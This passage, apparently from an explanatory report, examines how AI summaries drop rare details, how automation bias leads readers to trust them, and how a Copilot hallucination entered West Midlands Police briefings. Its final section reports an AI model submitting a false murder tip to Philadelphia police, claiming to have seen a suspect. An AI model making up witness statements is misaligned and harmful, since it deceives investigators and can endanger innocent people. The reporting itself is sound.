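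Other gaps remained after layering. Speakers of less widely used languages were generally represented less well, even when the models worked from the official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that those translations had already lost some content. The Claude models also included more of what left-of-centre parties said. With Phi-4, a similar difference became measurable only after layering, because the single-prompt summaries had left out too many speakers from every party.

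Asking for a longer summary may not fix weak coverage of the middle of the input. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) tested models that summarise four videos at once. On one set, the summaries covered the videos at either end better than those in the middle, and the gap grew from 2.3 to 4.2 points when the requested length rose from two sentences per video to six.

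### What many documents repeat

When a model summarises many items together, it tends to keep what most of them have in common. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example with three customer messages. Two are questions about booking train tickets, and one is a request for a cancellation and a refund. The summary is "Questions about booking train tickets", which leaves out the cancellation and refund request.

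*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found the same tendency on a larger scale. The study collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and tested 18 models as summarisers. The summaries represented minority views less well than majority ones. A small model trained on human ratings scored the summaries, but its scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48, which is too low to judge a particular summary.

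Repetition is a reasonable guide to importance when the reader wants to know what people are complaining about, but a poor one when the reader is looking for the single complaint that describes a crime. One remedy is to select the content in a separate step. In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025), a model extracts the key points from each document, and a statistical method then picks a set of points that are relevant but differ from one another. This improved coverage of the sources. However, the model can still miss a rare point during extraction, and the statistical method may not pick it even though it differs from the others.

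### One detail in 500 documents

Suppose a police force has 500 tips about the same neighbourhood, and one of them says that a man collects passports from a locker at the bus station. A model summarises each tip, combines the summaries in groups of 25 to make 20 reports, and combines the reports into one overview. If each of these three steps has an independent 80% chance of keeping the detail about the locker, the chance that it reaches the overview is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

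| Chance that each layer keeps the detail | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% |

If ten tips in ten different groups mentioned the locker, at least one of the 20 reports would almost certainly include it. Only the last layer could then lose it, so it would reach the overview at least 80% of the time. But the same pipeline can lose a lead half the time if only one tip mentions it. For such a lead to have a 90% chance of reaching the overview, each layer would have to keep it about 97% of the time.

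The 80% figure is an assumption, but one experiment found a similar rate. Zahn and Chana (*Facts as First-Class Objects*, 2026) stated 20 requirements once each in a long conversation about a software project. They had a model summarise the conversation, then repeatedly summarise the summary as work went on. On average, 91% of the requirements survived one round, 62% two and 46% three. That is an average of 77% per round.

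The experiment's requirements were all unusual choices, such as a limit of seven retries where three is normal. When one disappeared, the model reverted to the normal choice without indicating any doubt. A summary of police material could lose an odd detail in the same way and make the case look ordinary. However, the experiment concerned chat memory, and Zahn and Chana were promoting a rival way to store facts. Their results also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still answer 40% of questions after compressing one set of facts 37-fold, but none after compressing another fivefold.

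Sometimes a summary loses a detail because software cuts off text that exceeds a word limit, even if the model never judged the detail unimportant. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traced one fact, a person's favourite skincare brand, as GPT-6 Luna repeatedly rewrote a summary. The brand appeared 40% of the way through the summary in session 8 and, as the summary grew, 93% of the way through by session 30. The next rewrites all exceeded the word limit, so the software cut the last 159 to 630 words from each, and by session 35 the brand was gone.

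No later step can recover a lost detail from the summary alone. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses this with a standard result from information theory:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

Here X is the original text, Z is the summary, A is the answer to a future question, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This means the summary can never reveal more about the answer than the original did. The paper adds that later questions often depend on details that seem minor at the time, such as exact values, times, negations and rejected options.

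Keeping the original documents searchable avoids much of the loss. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a small model read a long document containing 12 facts. When it repeatedly overwrote its notes with new summaries, it could recall between 33% and 56% of the facts. When it kept the full text and searched it for each question, it recalled about 95%. But the researchers asked about every fact by name, whereas an analyst who doesn't know about a fact has no reason to search for it.

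### Learning from clinicians' summaries

Two methods published in November 2026 try to find omissions without a human-written summary to compare against. *OmitEHR* learns from old hospital records which information is important. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a short account of the stay, and what it includes shows what the doctor considered important. Lin and colleagues used 5,000 admissions with 2.9 million sentences of notes. They had GPT-5-mini label each sentence by whether the doctor's account reflected it, then trained a smaller model to predict those labels.

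For a new patient, the trained model scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100, however long the record is. A language model then checks which of these the AI-written summary doesn't cover, and those become candidate omissions. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also reviewed ten from a comparison system in which GPT-5-mini judged salience without special training.

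| | OmitEHR | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Confirmed by both | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

These figures measure precision. The study did not measure recall, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. The method probably misses many omissions. On test records, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of those labelled as belonging in the summary, and the method never checked whether the summary covered the rest. The labels also agreed only moderately with clinicians' judgements.

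The clinicians saw a short AI-written explanation with each candidate omission, which may have swayed them. The researchers did not mix in sentences that were clearly unimportant or already covered in the summary, so the study can't show how often the clinicians would have confirmed a false omission. All the records came from one medical centre.

### Changing a fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary covers a fact by changing that fact in the source. For example, if the minutes of a meeting say that nearly three quarters of primary schools did well, the method changes this to two thirds, leaves the summary alone and uses a language model to calculate how probable the summary is given each version. A summary that mentions three quarters should become less probable after the change, while one that leaves the figure out should hardly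 be affected.

effect of the change = average log-probability of the summary's tokens with the original source − the same average with the altered source

A small effect suggests an omission. The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without it. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that the method rates a random summary missing the fact as more suspicious than a random one containing it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

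| Test | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| One altered fact | 0.71–0.78 |
| Average over up to three alterations | 0.76–0.83 |
| Alteration taken from a different example | 0.53–0.55 |
| One altered fact, after subtracting the effect of rewording | 0.59–0.62 |

The third row is reassuring because it shows that the method responds to the right fact and not to just any edit. The last row is a problem because rewording the source without changing its meaning also changes the probability of the summary, and most of the method's advantage over guessing disappeared once the researchers subtracted that effect. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" gave the right answer, but subtracting the effect of a harmless change to "straightforward" reversed it. The method therefore partly detects whether the summary shares words with the source.

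The method measures whether a summary covers a fact that someone has already named, so the user has to decide which facts matter. It also needs access to the model's probabilities. An automatic check found defects in how 12 of the 80 pairs were constructed, but removing those pairs barely changed the scores.

### What police or intelligence use would require

To train a version of OmitEHR, an agency would need thousands of past items with human-written summaries. ICE's specialists write reports on tips, but those also draw on database searches, so they don't summarize the tip alone. The larger problem is that a model trained on old summaries learns what analysts usually thought worth mentioning. It might reliably flag a missing name or date but overlook the omission of the locker at the bus station, because no earlier case involved a locker.

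The most useful test would measure recall on rare details. People could read a sample of complete files without seeing any summary and mark everything a colleague would need to know. Testers could also plant details that appear in only one document, then count how often the method flags the ones a summary omits. If it caught 90 of 100 such omissions, its true detection rate would probably be between 83% and 94%. The test would need separate results for different languages and for details from the start, middle and end of the input.

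COVERAGE-TRACE would first have to work on summaries that reword their source, as any summary of slang or foreign-language text must. Even then, it would suit only facts that an agency can list in advance, such as whether a tip mentions a weapon or a child in danger.

The agency would also have to show that the checking saves time. With ten candidate sentences for each of the 1,089 flagged items in the imagined collection, reviewers would have 10,890 sentences to check. At half a minute each, that would take about 91 hours, the same time as reading the flagged items themselves at five minutes each. For short tips, reviewers might as well read the originals. The method makes more sense for long case files, where a full reading takes hours.

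Neither study tested a layered pipeline, in which summaries are themselves summarized. A check of such a pipeline would have to compare the final overview with the original documents, because comparing it only with the layer below would miss everything that earlier layers had dropped.

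## Why readers trust fluent summaries

An invented arrest in a summary does little harm if the reader checks the original tip. Automation bias makes readers less likely to check, which leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, such as searching police databases for Daly's arrest for document fraud when the tip mentions only his brother's arrest. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as never reading an urgent tip that the model put in a routine category. Here "omission" means the reader's failure to look, not a fact missing from a summary.

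Researchers who study language models often write about overreliance instead of trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. People overrely when they accept a wrong output or hand over a task they should have kept. By that definition, an analyst who distrusts summaries still overrelies on them if she has 200 to get through in a morning and accepts some that are wrong.

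### Experts who gave up correct answers

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias among 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was an image-recognition program, not a language model, and it made substantial errors on about half of the images. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

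One kind of DNA test needs samples with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert switched from the right side to the wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. In another 29, an expert switched from the wrong side to the right one after seeing a correct estimate. Following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good on this yes-or-no question. But the experts' percentages were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI's help. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

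The 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and this error could not happen, so the rate among wrong AI estimates must be higher. But some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Someone who answers 24% one day may answer 27% two weeks later for no particular reason, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often this happens.

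Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with an older review, in which clinicians changed correct answers to follow wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. Those figures come from studies of earlier decision aids, for tasks such as reading heart traces, and may not hold for written summaries.

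### Prose that sounds informed

The pathologists saw a number and some markings on an image, whereas a language model gives its readers prose. Readers have long judged writers by their prose. Clear, orderly writing used to be fair evidence that the writer understood the subject, because it was hard to produce without that understanding. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users now mistake polished writing for reliability.

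In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledgeable readers can recognise machine prose. Their 69 participants had expertise in machine learning, and most had a doctorate or were working towards one. The researchers used papers from before ChatGPT's release, with three abstracts for each: the original, one that a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) wrote from the full paper, and a version of the original edited by the model. They told some participants the source of each abstract and asked the other 33 to guess it.

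Participants correctly guessed how an abstract had been written 35 times out of 98, or 36%, when chance would give 33%. Of the 33 abstracts that the model had written by itself, they recognised three and took 20 for purely human work. One participant attributed a machine-written abstract to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small for its time, so today's larger models are probably no easier to recognise.

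Participants also rated how far they trusted each abstract, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess the author | Readers who knew the author |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Human, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |

In the first column, none of the ratings differs reliably from zero. Readers trusted the human and edited abstracts more when they knew who wrote them, but knowing made almost no difference for the machine-written ones. Without a label, then, readers trusted machine prose about as much as human prose.

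The researchers planted no errors and asked about authorship, not accuracy, so the study does not show that readers believed false statements. But style is a poor guide to accuracy. Raters in Liu and colleagues' comparison found summaries by GPT and Claude more coherent than human ones but less faithful, so a reader who took coherence as a sign of accuracy would have preferred the less faithful summaries.

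### Deciding from a summary

People who read a summary can reach a different decision from people who read the source. The evidence so far is mostly about shopping. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The experiment had 70 participants, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. In one example, the summary of a headlamp review left out the complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port.

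The university attributes the result to models making reviews sound more positive. This seems to conflict with a finding by Alessa and colleagues, from the same university, that the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. The reviews in the experiment may have been different, or a short, tidy text may encourage people to buy even when its tone is flatter.

In a second study, *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (2026), 31% of participants said they would buy after reading unranked reviews, 59% after ranked reviews and 76% after a summary tailored to them. They spent the most time on the unranked reviews, an average of 59 seconds, and the least on the summaries, even though the summaries left them most willing to buy. Neither study had a correct answer to check decisions against, so the summary readers did not necessarily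 decide worse, since a good summary should change the minds of people who would otherwise stop partway through the reviews.

### The first account a reader sees

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information received. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested it in *First Impressions* with 278 Americans who were choosing products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Everyone first read the product description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. The researchers edited Amazon's AI summaries by hand to give each product a positive and a negative version covering the same features. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

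The table shows how far the AI summary moved their ratings in the direction it leaned. The figures come from the study's statistical model and are for someone with an average prior rating.

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

The same negative summary had more than twice the effect when it came before the reviews as when it came after them. Positive summaries had little effect in either position, perhaps because the descriptions had already left a good impression. The reviews were about equally influential before and after the summary.

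When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided with the reviews. In those cases, 46% of ratings stayed the same after the AI summary, but only 23% did after the reviews. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The result suggests that the source can still change a first impression, which is encouraging for anyone who wants analysts to check summaries. However, the experiment showed every participant both texts. A specialist at ICE's tip line sees the BLUF first, the position in which the summary had the most influence in this experiment, and may never see the full tip. A vivid one-star review is also easier to believe than a rambling web form, so the tip might correct the summary less effectively than the reviews did.

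Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes changed their ratings more. If people don't notice how much a summary influences them, asking analysts whether they rely on summaries won't be enough to establish whether they do.

Rosbach and colleagues found a different form of anchoring, because their experts had made their own estimates two weeks before seeing the AI's. They modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the two, with a weight of 0.55 on the expert's earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Giving another opinion nearly half the weight can be sensible, since the average of two independent estimates is often more accurate than either one. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though not as far as when it was good.

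A reader can't average a summary with the truth in this way. Daly either has an arrest record or he doesn't.

### Why checking feels like a waste of time

To check a summary, a reader has to open the source, find the passage and perhaps wait for a translation. Even a little extra work can discourage checking. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected its errors less often when a correction took extra work. The original paper, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), also reports that people who were more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors. Paying participants for accuracy did not improve their performance, and the researchers suspect that participants were already trying hard. The task was labelling, so these findings apply to summaries only by analogy.

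A citation makes the source easy to reach, but it can also reassure readers who never click on it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites experiments in which users trusted answers more when they included references, even irrelevant or invented ones, but trust fell when users looked the references up.

Time pressure makes checking even harder. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research from aviation, medicine and the military, which attributes automation bias to limited attention. People with a heavy mental load skip checks because they have no attention left for them. In the pathology study, a ten-second countdown raised the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts gave up correct answers in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, but the resulting errors averaged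 28 points with it and 19 without. With so few cases, that difference may be partly due to chance. The countdown also only roughly approximates the pressure of a constant backlog.

A long run of correct summaries makes checking seem even less worthwhile, and better models produce longer runs. If comparing a summary with its source takes five minutes, a reader who checks every summary will find a faulty one about every 50 minutes at Vectara's 10% error rate for long documents. At the 0.8% rate for short articles, finding one will take over ten hours.

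A run of seemingly good summaries may also look better than it is. If 10% of summaries contain an error, the chance that 20 in a row contain none is only 12%. But a reader who opens none of the sources will probably think all 20 are good, because most of the errors aren't visible in the summaries themselves. The reader then trusts the summaries more, without any evidence that they are accurate.

It is less clear how quickly a run of accurate outputs changes people's behaviour. *Bias in the Loop* found that the number of AI errors on the first few screens did not affect how well people did later. That is much less exposure than months of daily use, so the experiment does not rule out a slower effect.

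Rarity has a similar effect on how people review unflagged items. The imagined collection has 98,911 of them, including ten relevant ones. Someone who read 100 a day would find a relevant item every 99 days on average. After three months without a find, most people would stop looking and would routinely miss the relevant items. Psychologists have found a related effect in visual search, where people checking luggage images for weapons miss a larger share of the weapons when they are rare. It is not known how far this effect applies to reading tips.

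Tiredness can encourage the same error. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) describe reviewers of text and images who, once mentally fatigued, look only at what the AI has highlighted.

### What users say about checking

Ryser and colleagues cite two surveys suggesting that many people don't check AI output. In a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, fewer than a third of users said they regularly verified AI content. These figures are self-reported, and people may exaggerate their diligence or forget the checks they make without thinking. The shoppers in Wang and colleagues' experiment misjudged their own reliance.

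Ryser and colleagues also surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Among those who used chatbots, 68% said they had come across a hallucination. Asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% said not at all, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust could still be low, since some respondents had been sceptical from the start. A few learned about hallucinations from the survey, including one who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop.

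Most of those who had noticed a hallucination and described it said they recognized it by the poor quality of the content. Readers can spot nonsense and contradictions this way, but not a summary that says "this spring" where the tip says "last spring".

Some respondents said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted the answers fully when a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. This is sensible for someone who knows the stakes before asking, but in triage the reader often learns them from the summary. If the summary makes a serious threat sound like a quarrel between neighbours, the item won't seem to need checking.

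### The deepCOM trial

In a German experiment closer to intelligence work, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested a tool called deepCOM on soldiers taking a master's degree in intelligence and security. The soldiers had 30 minutes to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles. Governments gave conflicting accounts of the attack, and only about a third of the articles were directly useful.

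The researchers randomly gave 14 participants the full tool, which answered questions with references, condensed each paragraph to a sentence and highlighted names, places and dates. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Seven serving soldiers with intelligence experience did the task without a time limit, and their work served as the standard. They took almost four hours on average.

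| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on written questions | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| Average distance from the experts' probability ratings, on a five-step scale | 0.85 | 1.04 |

The gain in the written score is large and unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. It came mainly from questions with short factual answers. The AI group had no clear advantage on questions that required weighing conflicting accounts. The difference in probability ratings is small and only just statistically significant.

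Having the AI did not make the soldiers more confident in their judgements, possibly because they knew they hadn't had time to read everything. The pathologists rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 5 with AI and 3.3 without, and they relied on the AI more when they felt more confident.

The researchers planted no errors, so the trial measured the benefit of the tool but not the harm from its mistakes. It can't isolate the effect of the summaries either, because the AI group also had better search. One of the four authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

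Three participants had planned to use highlighted names to find relevant articles, but gave up because the highlighting labelled people as places, an error they could see at a glance. The summaries, which participants rated 4.2 out of 5 for suitability, had a weakness that was harder to see. When the researchers tried different settings, they found that the model added too much knowledge from its training. A participant who did not compare the summary with the article would have had no reason to lose trust in it.

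### Experts, volunteers and too much distrust

Studies of automation bias disagree, and the choice of participants may explain much of the disagreement. In Ziadeh and Knoche's survey of AI tools for data analysis, nine studies found the bias and four did not. Five of those that found it used paid online volunteers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant training but gave them tasks that weren't part of their work. Where experts did a task from their own work, three studies found much weaker evidence of the bias, and the four negative studies were all of this kind. (The breakdown adds up to ten positive studies, not nine, so the counts are approximate.)

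Online volunteers who earn a fixed fee have a strong incentive to accept the AI's answer and move on. Results from these volunteers, including the shoppers, may therefore overstate how easily a summary would sway a fraud investigator who has to defend the case. The type of task may also matter, because most of the studies that found an effect used prediction tasks, and predictions are harder to check than facts about the present.

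Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Rosbach and colleagues found an average reliance of 0.51 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). The most experienced group scored about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, other things being equal. Even so, some of these experts gave up correct answers while doing a routine part of their job. Alessa and colleagues cite research in which experts working with language models accepted most suggestions with little revision.

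None of these experiments put a known error into a language model's summary and measured how often working analysts caught it. The experts studied were mostly using other tools, and the research on summaries mostly tested shoppers and students. A police or intelligence unit therefore has no published error rate to use and would have to test its own staff. The findings on order suggest testing whether analysts do better when they form a view of the source before seeing the summary.

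Too little trust is also a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues call it underreliance, and researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for rejecting a useful system, for example after seeing it make a mistake. The pathologists showed some of this aversion. They were reluctant to accept the AI's estimates when these contradicted their own, whether the AI was right or wrong, although its help improved their accuracy overall.

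Such distrust is understandable because relevant items are rare. In the imagined collection, eleven of every twelve flags are false, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time. That reviewer would also discard all 90 relevant items the system found.

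## How an unchecked flag becomes a finding

People who receive a flag usually rewrite it before passing it on. The new version can read like a finding even if nobody has checked it against the source material, and this can happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule.

### One tip through four hand-offs

In the invented tip about Daly, the writer's cousin works at Daly's garage and thinks he "may have got a passport for a man last spring". This time the model's summary is fairly good. It keeps the doubt, mentions the cousin and is labelled as machine output. Its one error is the word "forged", which isn't in the tip.

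| Hand-off | What the recipient reads | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model to tip-line specialist | "AI summary: tipster's cousin thinks garage owner Daly may have supplied a forged passport last spring." | The model has added "forged". |
| Specialist to regional office | "A tip indicates that Daly, who owns a garage on Mill Road, may have supplied a forged passport." | The AI label and the cousin are gone. |
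| Regional office to document-fraud unit | "Tip-line reporting links Daly to the supply of forged passports." | "May" is gone, and one passport has become several. |
| Fraud unit to the officer planning a search | "Daly is known to supply forged passports." | Nothing shows that this began as an allegation. |

Each change has an innocent explanation. The specialist leaves out the cousin to keep the report short. The regional office's database has fields for a name, an address and an offence, but none for "thinks" or "may". The fraud unit writes "known" because Daly's name is now in its files, but the officer reads the word as a statement about what Daly does.

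The link to the source weakens in the same way. The specialist can open the tip, but the regional office has only the specialist's report, and the fraud unit cites the regional office. An officer who wonders where "forged" came from would have to ask three groups, and the last would have to find the tip and compare it with the summary.

Few officers will do that, because each recipient has some reason to think a colleague has already checked. The specialist expects the regional office to investigate, and the regional office believes the specialist has done the research. Suppose anyone who compares a statement with its source catches an error 80% of the time. One person who always checks lets 20% of errors through. Four people who each check one statement in five let through about 50% (0.84⁴), even if they work independently and all have access to the original, which the last three recipients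 in Daly's case lack.

### Two reports from one summary

Suppose the tip line also stores the model's summary in a database that it shares with the local police. A police analyst searches for Mill Road and writes in a local report that the garage has links to forged passports. The officer planning the search now has two reports from different organisations, in different words, that seem to confirm each other. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. The word "forged" could reveal that the reports share a source, since two independent witnesses would be unlikely to make the same mistake. But only someone who has read the tip would notice that it never used the word.

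In the imagined collection, 90 of the 1,089 flags are true, so a flagged item has an 8% chance of being relevant. The table shows how that chance changes when a second report agrees with the first. In each case, the second system catches 90% of relevant items.

| Source of the second report | True flags it repeats, of 90 | False flags it repeats, of 999 | Chance that an item with both is relevant |
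|---|---|---|---|
| A system whose errors are independent | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| A system that repeats half of the false flags | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| A copy of the first report | 90 | 999 | 8% |

An officer who mistakes a copy for independent confirmation will therefore be almost certain of something that is probably false. The middle row shows why a second model's agreement about the same text should not be treated as proof. Models can share mistakes, and the five models in the earlier study of human labels were often wrong even when they all agreed.

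### The match that never took place

A British police force passed on false statements in much this way in 2025, although AI accounts for only some of them. On 6 November, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting fans allowed. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban to a safety advisory group, a body convened by the city council to advise on the safety of events. The home secretary asked Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, to examine the evidence. In a letter of 14 January 2026, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, gave this order of events:

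- On 1 October, an officer held an online meeting with Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded it. The officer turned handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of the notes.
- On 7 October, the force's tactical commander briefed the advisory group orally. Cooke found that briefing materially accurate.
- On 10 October, the officer in overall command wrote to the group's chair. The letter made inaccurate and unbalanced claims about Amsterdam.
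- On 16 October, after another oral briefing, which did not repeat those claims, the group advised that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets.
- On 24 October, after public criticism of the ban, the group met again. The chair had asked the police for a written report to support what was meant to be "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

The false match appears in the last of these documents. According to the report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke lists this error first among eight inaccuracies.

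| Claim in the report of 24 October | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | The match never happened |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and say they mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
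| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police mentioned one flag, and official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one alleged assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
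| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke attributes only the first of these to AI. A member of the force told his inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The other seven look much like the errors that language models make in summaries. Some merge sources or exaggerate numbers, and the one about the canal presents the victim as the attacker. A reader could not have told from the text which statements came from AI.

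### Who checked the police report

The force's intelligence department should have validated this material, but some of it never went through that department. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report. The chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Checking a public fixture list would have been enough to rule out the West Ham match.

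The force may already have had the right answer. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision* reports how Craig Guildford, the chief constable, explained the mistake to MPs in January. He said that an officer had searched football intelligence systems for earlier matches, found nothing and then "basically Googled" them. Guildford later withdrew the part about Google. If the rest is correct, someone searched elsewhere after the official systems returned nothing, when they could have questioned whether the match had taken place.

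*Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, describes several people who trusted the previous person instead of the evidence. Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs he had no concern about the integrity of the officer who spoke to the Dutch police, or about what that officer had documented. The police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, said he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, but at the same hearing quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted it. The committee also criticised the advisory group for not challenging claims about events on the public record.

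Guildford, the chief constable, also gave Parliament an unchecked account of how the match had got into the report. In December he told the committee that it came from "social media scraping", not an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI, and that he had a note on the subject. Six days later he wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot, although others in the force knew by then.

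Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, had influenced the force's assessment of Maccabi's fans. By 24 October the police were defending a recommendation they had already made in public. People in that position are less likely to double-check a claim that supports their recommendation, whether it comes from a colleague or from Copilot. Readers' trust in fluent text may also have contributed, but neither inquiry tested that.

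### Did the AI errors cause the ban?

The false match cannot have caused the original advice, because it appears in a report written eight days later. The sentence that Cooke quotes also doesn't mention any trouble at the match. Computing nevertheless describes the match as helping to justify the ban. Even the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) says the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision". "The decision" could mean the fresh consideration, after which the ban stayed in place, but a reader would probably take it to mean the decision of 16 October.

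Other AI output did reach the group's chair before the ban, however. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. According to the committee, the letter of 10 October included some information from an AI search. It gives three examples of questionable claims in that letter, but doesn't say which of them came from AI:

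- The Dutch police deployed 2,000 officers.
- "People were thrown into the river".
- The disorder was organised and targeted at Muslim communities.

The first may well have had a human source, since the force's own records of the Dutch briefing contain the same figure.

The commander's report then repeated inaccuracies from the letter, and senior officers used AI-generated claims at a meeting of the advisory group and in evidence to Parliament. One officer told inspectors that the force had drawn its main media messages from the report. The letter, the report and the officers' testimony largely agreed, so comparing them was a weaker test than calling the Dutch police. When *The Sunday Times* called in November, the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the account.

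It is still unclear whether accurate evidence would have changed the decision. The police had good reason to expect serious trouble, including intelligence that some local people had called on others to "arm themselves". Cooke noted that the inaccurate claims would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation, even though the commanders left those claims out of the oral briefing on 16 October. It is therefore plausible that the claims had some influence, but nobody can say how much.

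The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he has since retired. In August 2026 the IOPC announced it was investigating him and four others. It saw indications of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. The force has barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), which also covers the inspectorate's recommendations on checking and declaring AI output.

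### A machine at the start of the chain

In Birmingham, AI output entered the process during research, but it can also be the tip itself. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an AI model filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and described seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

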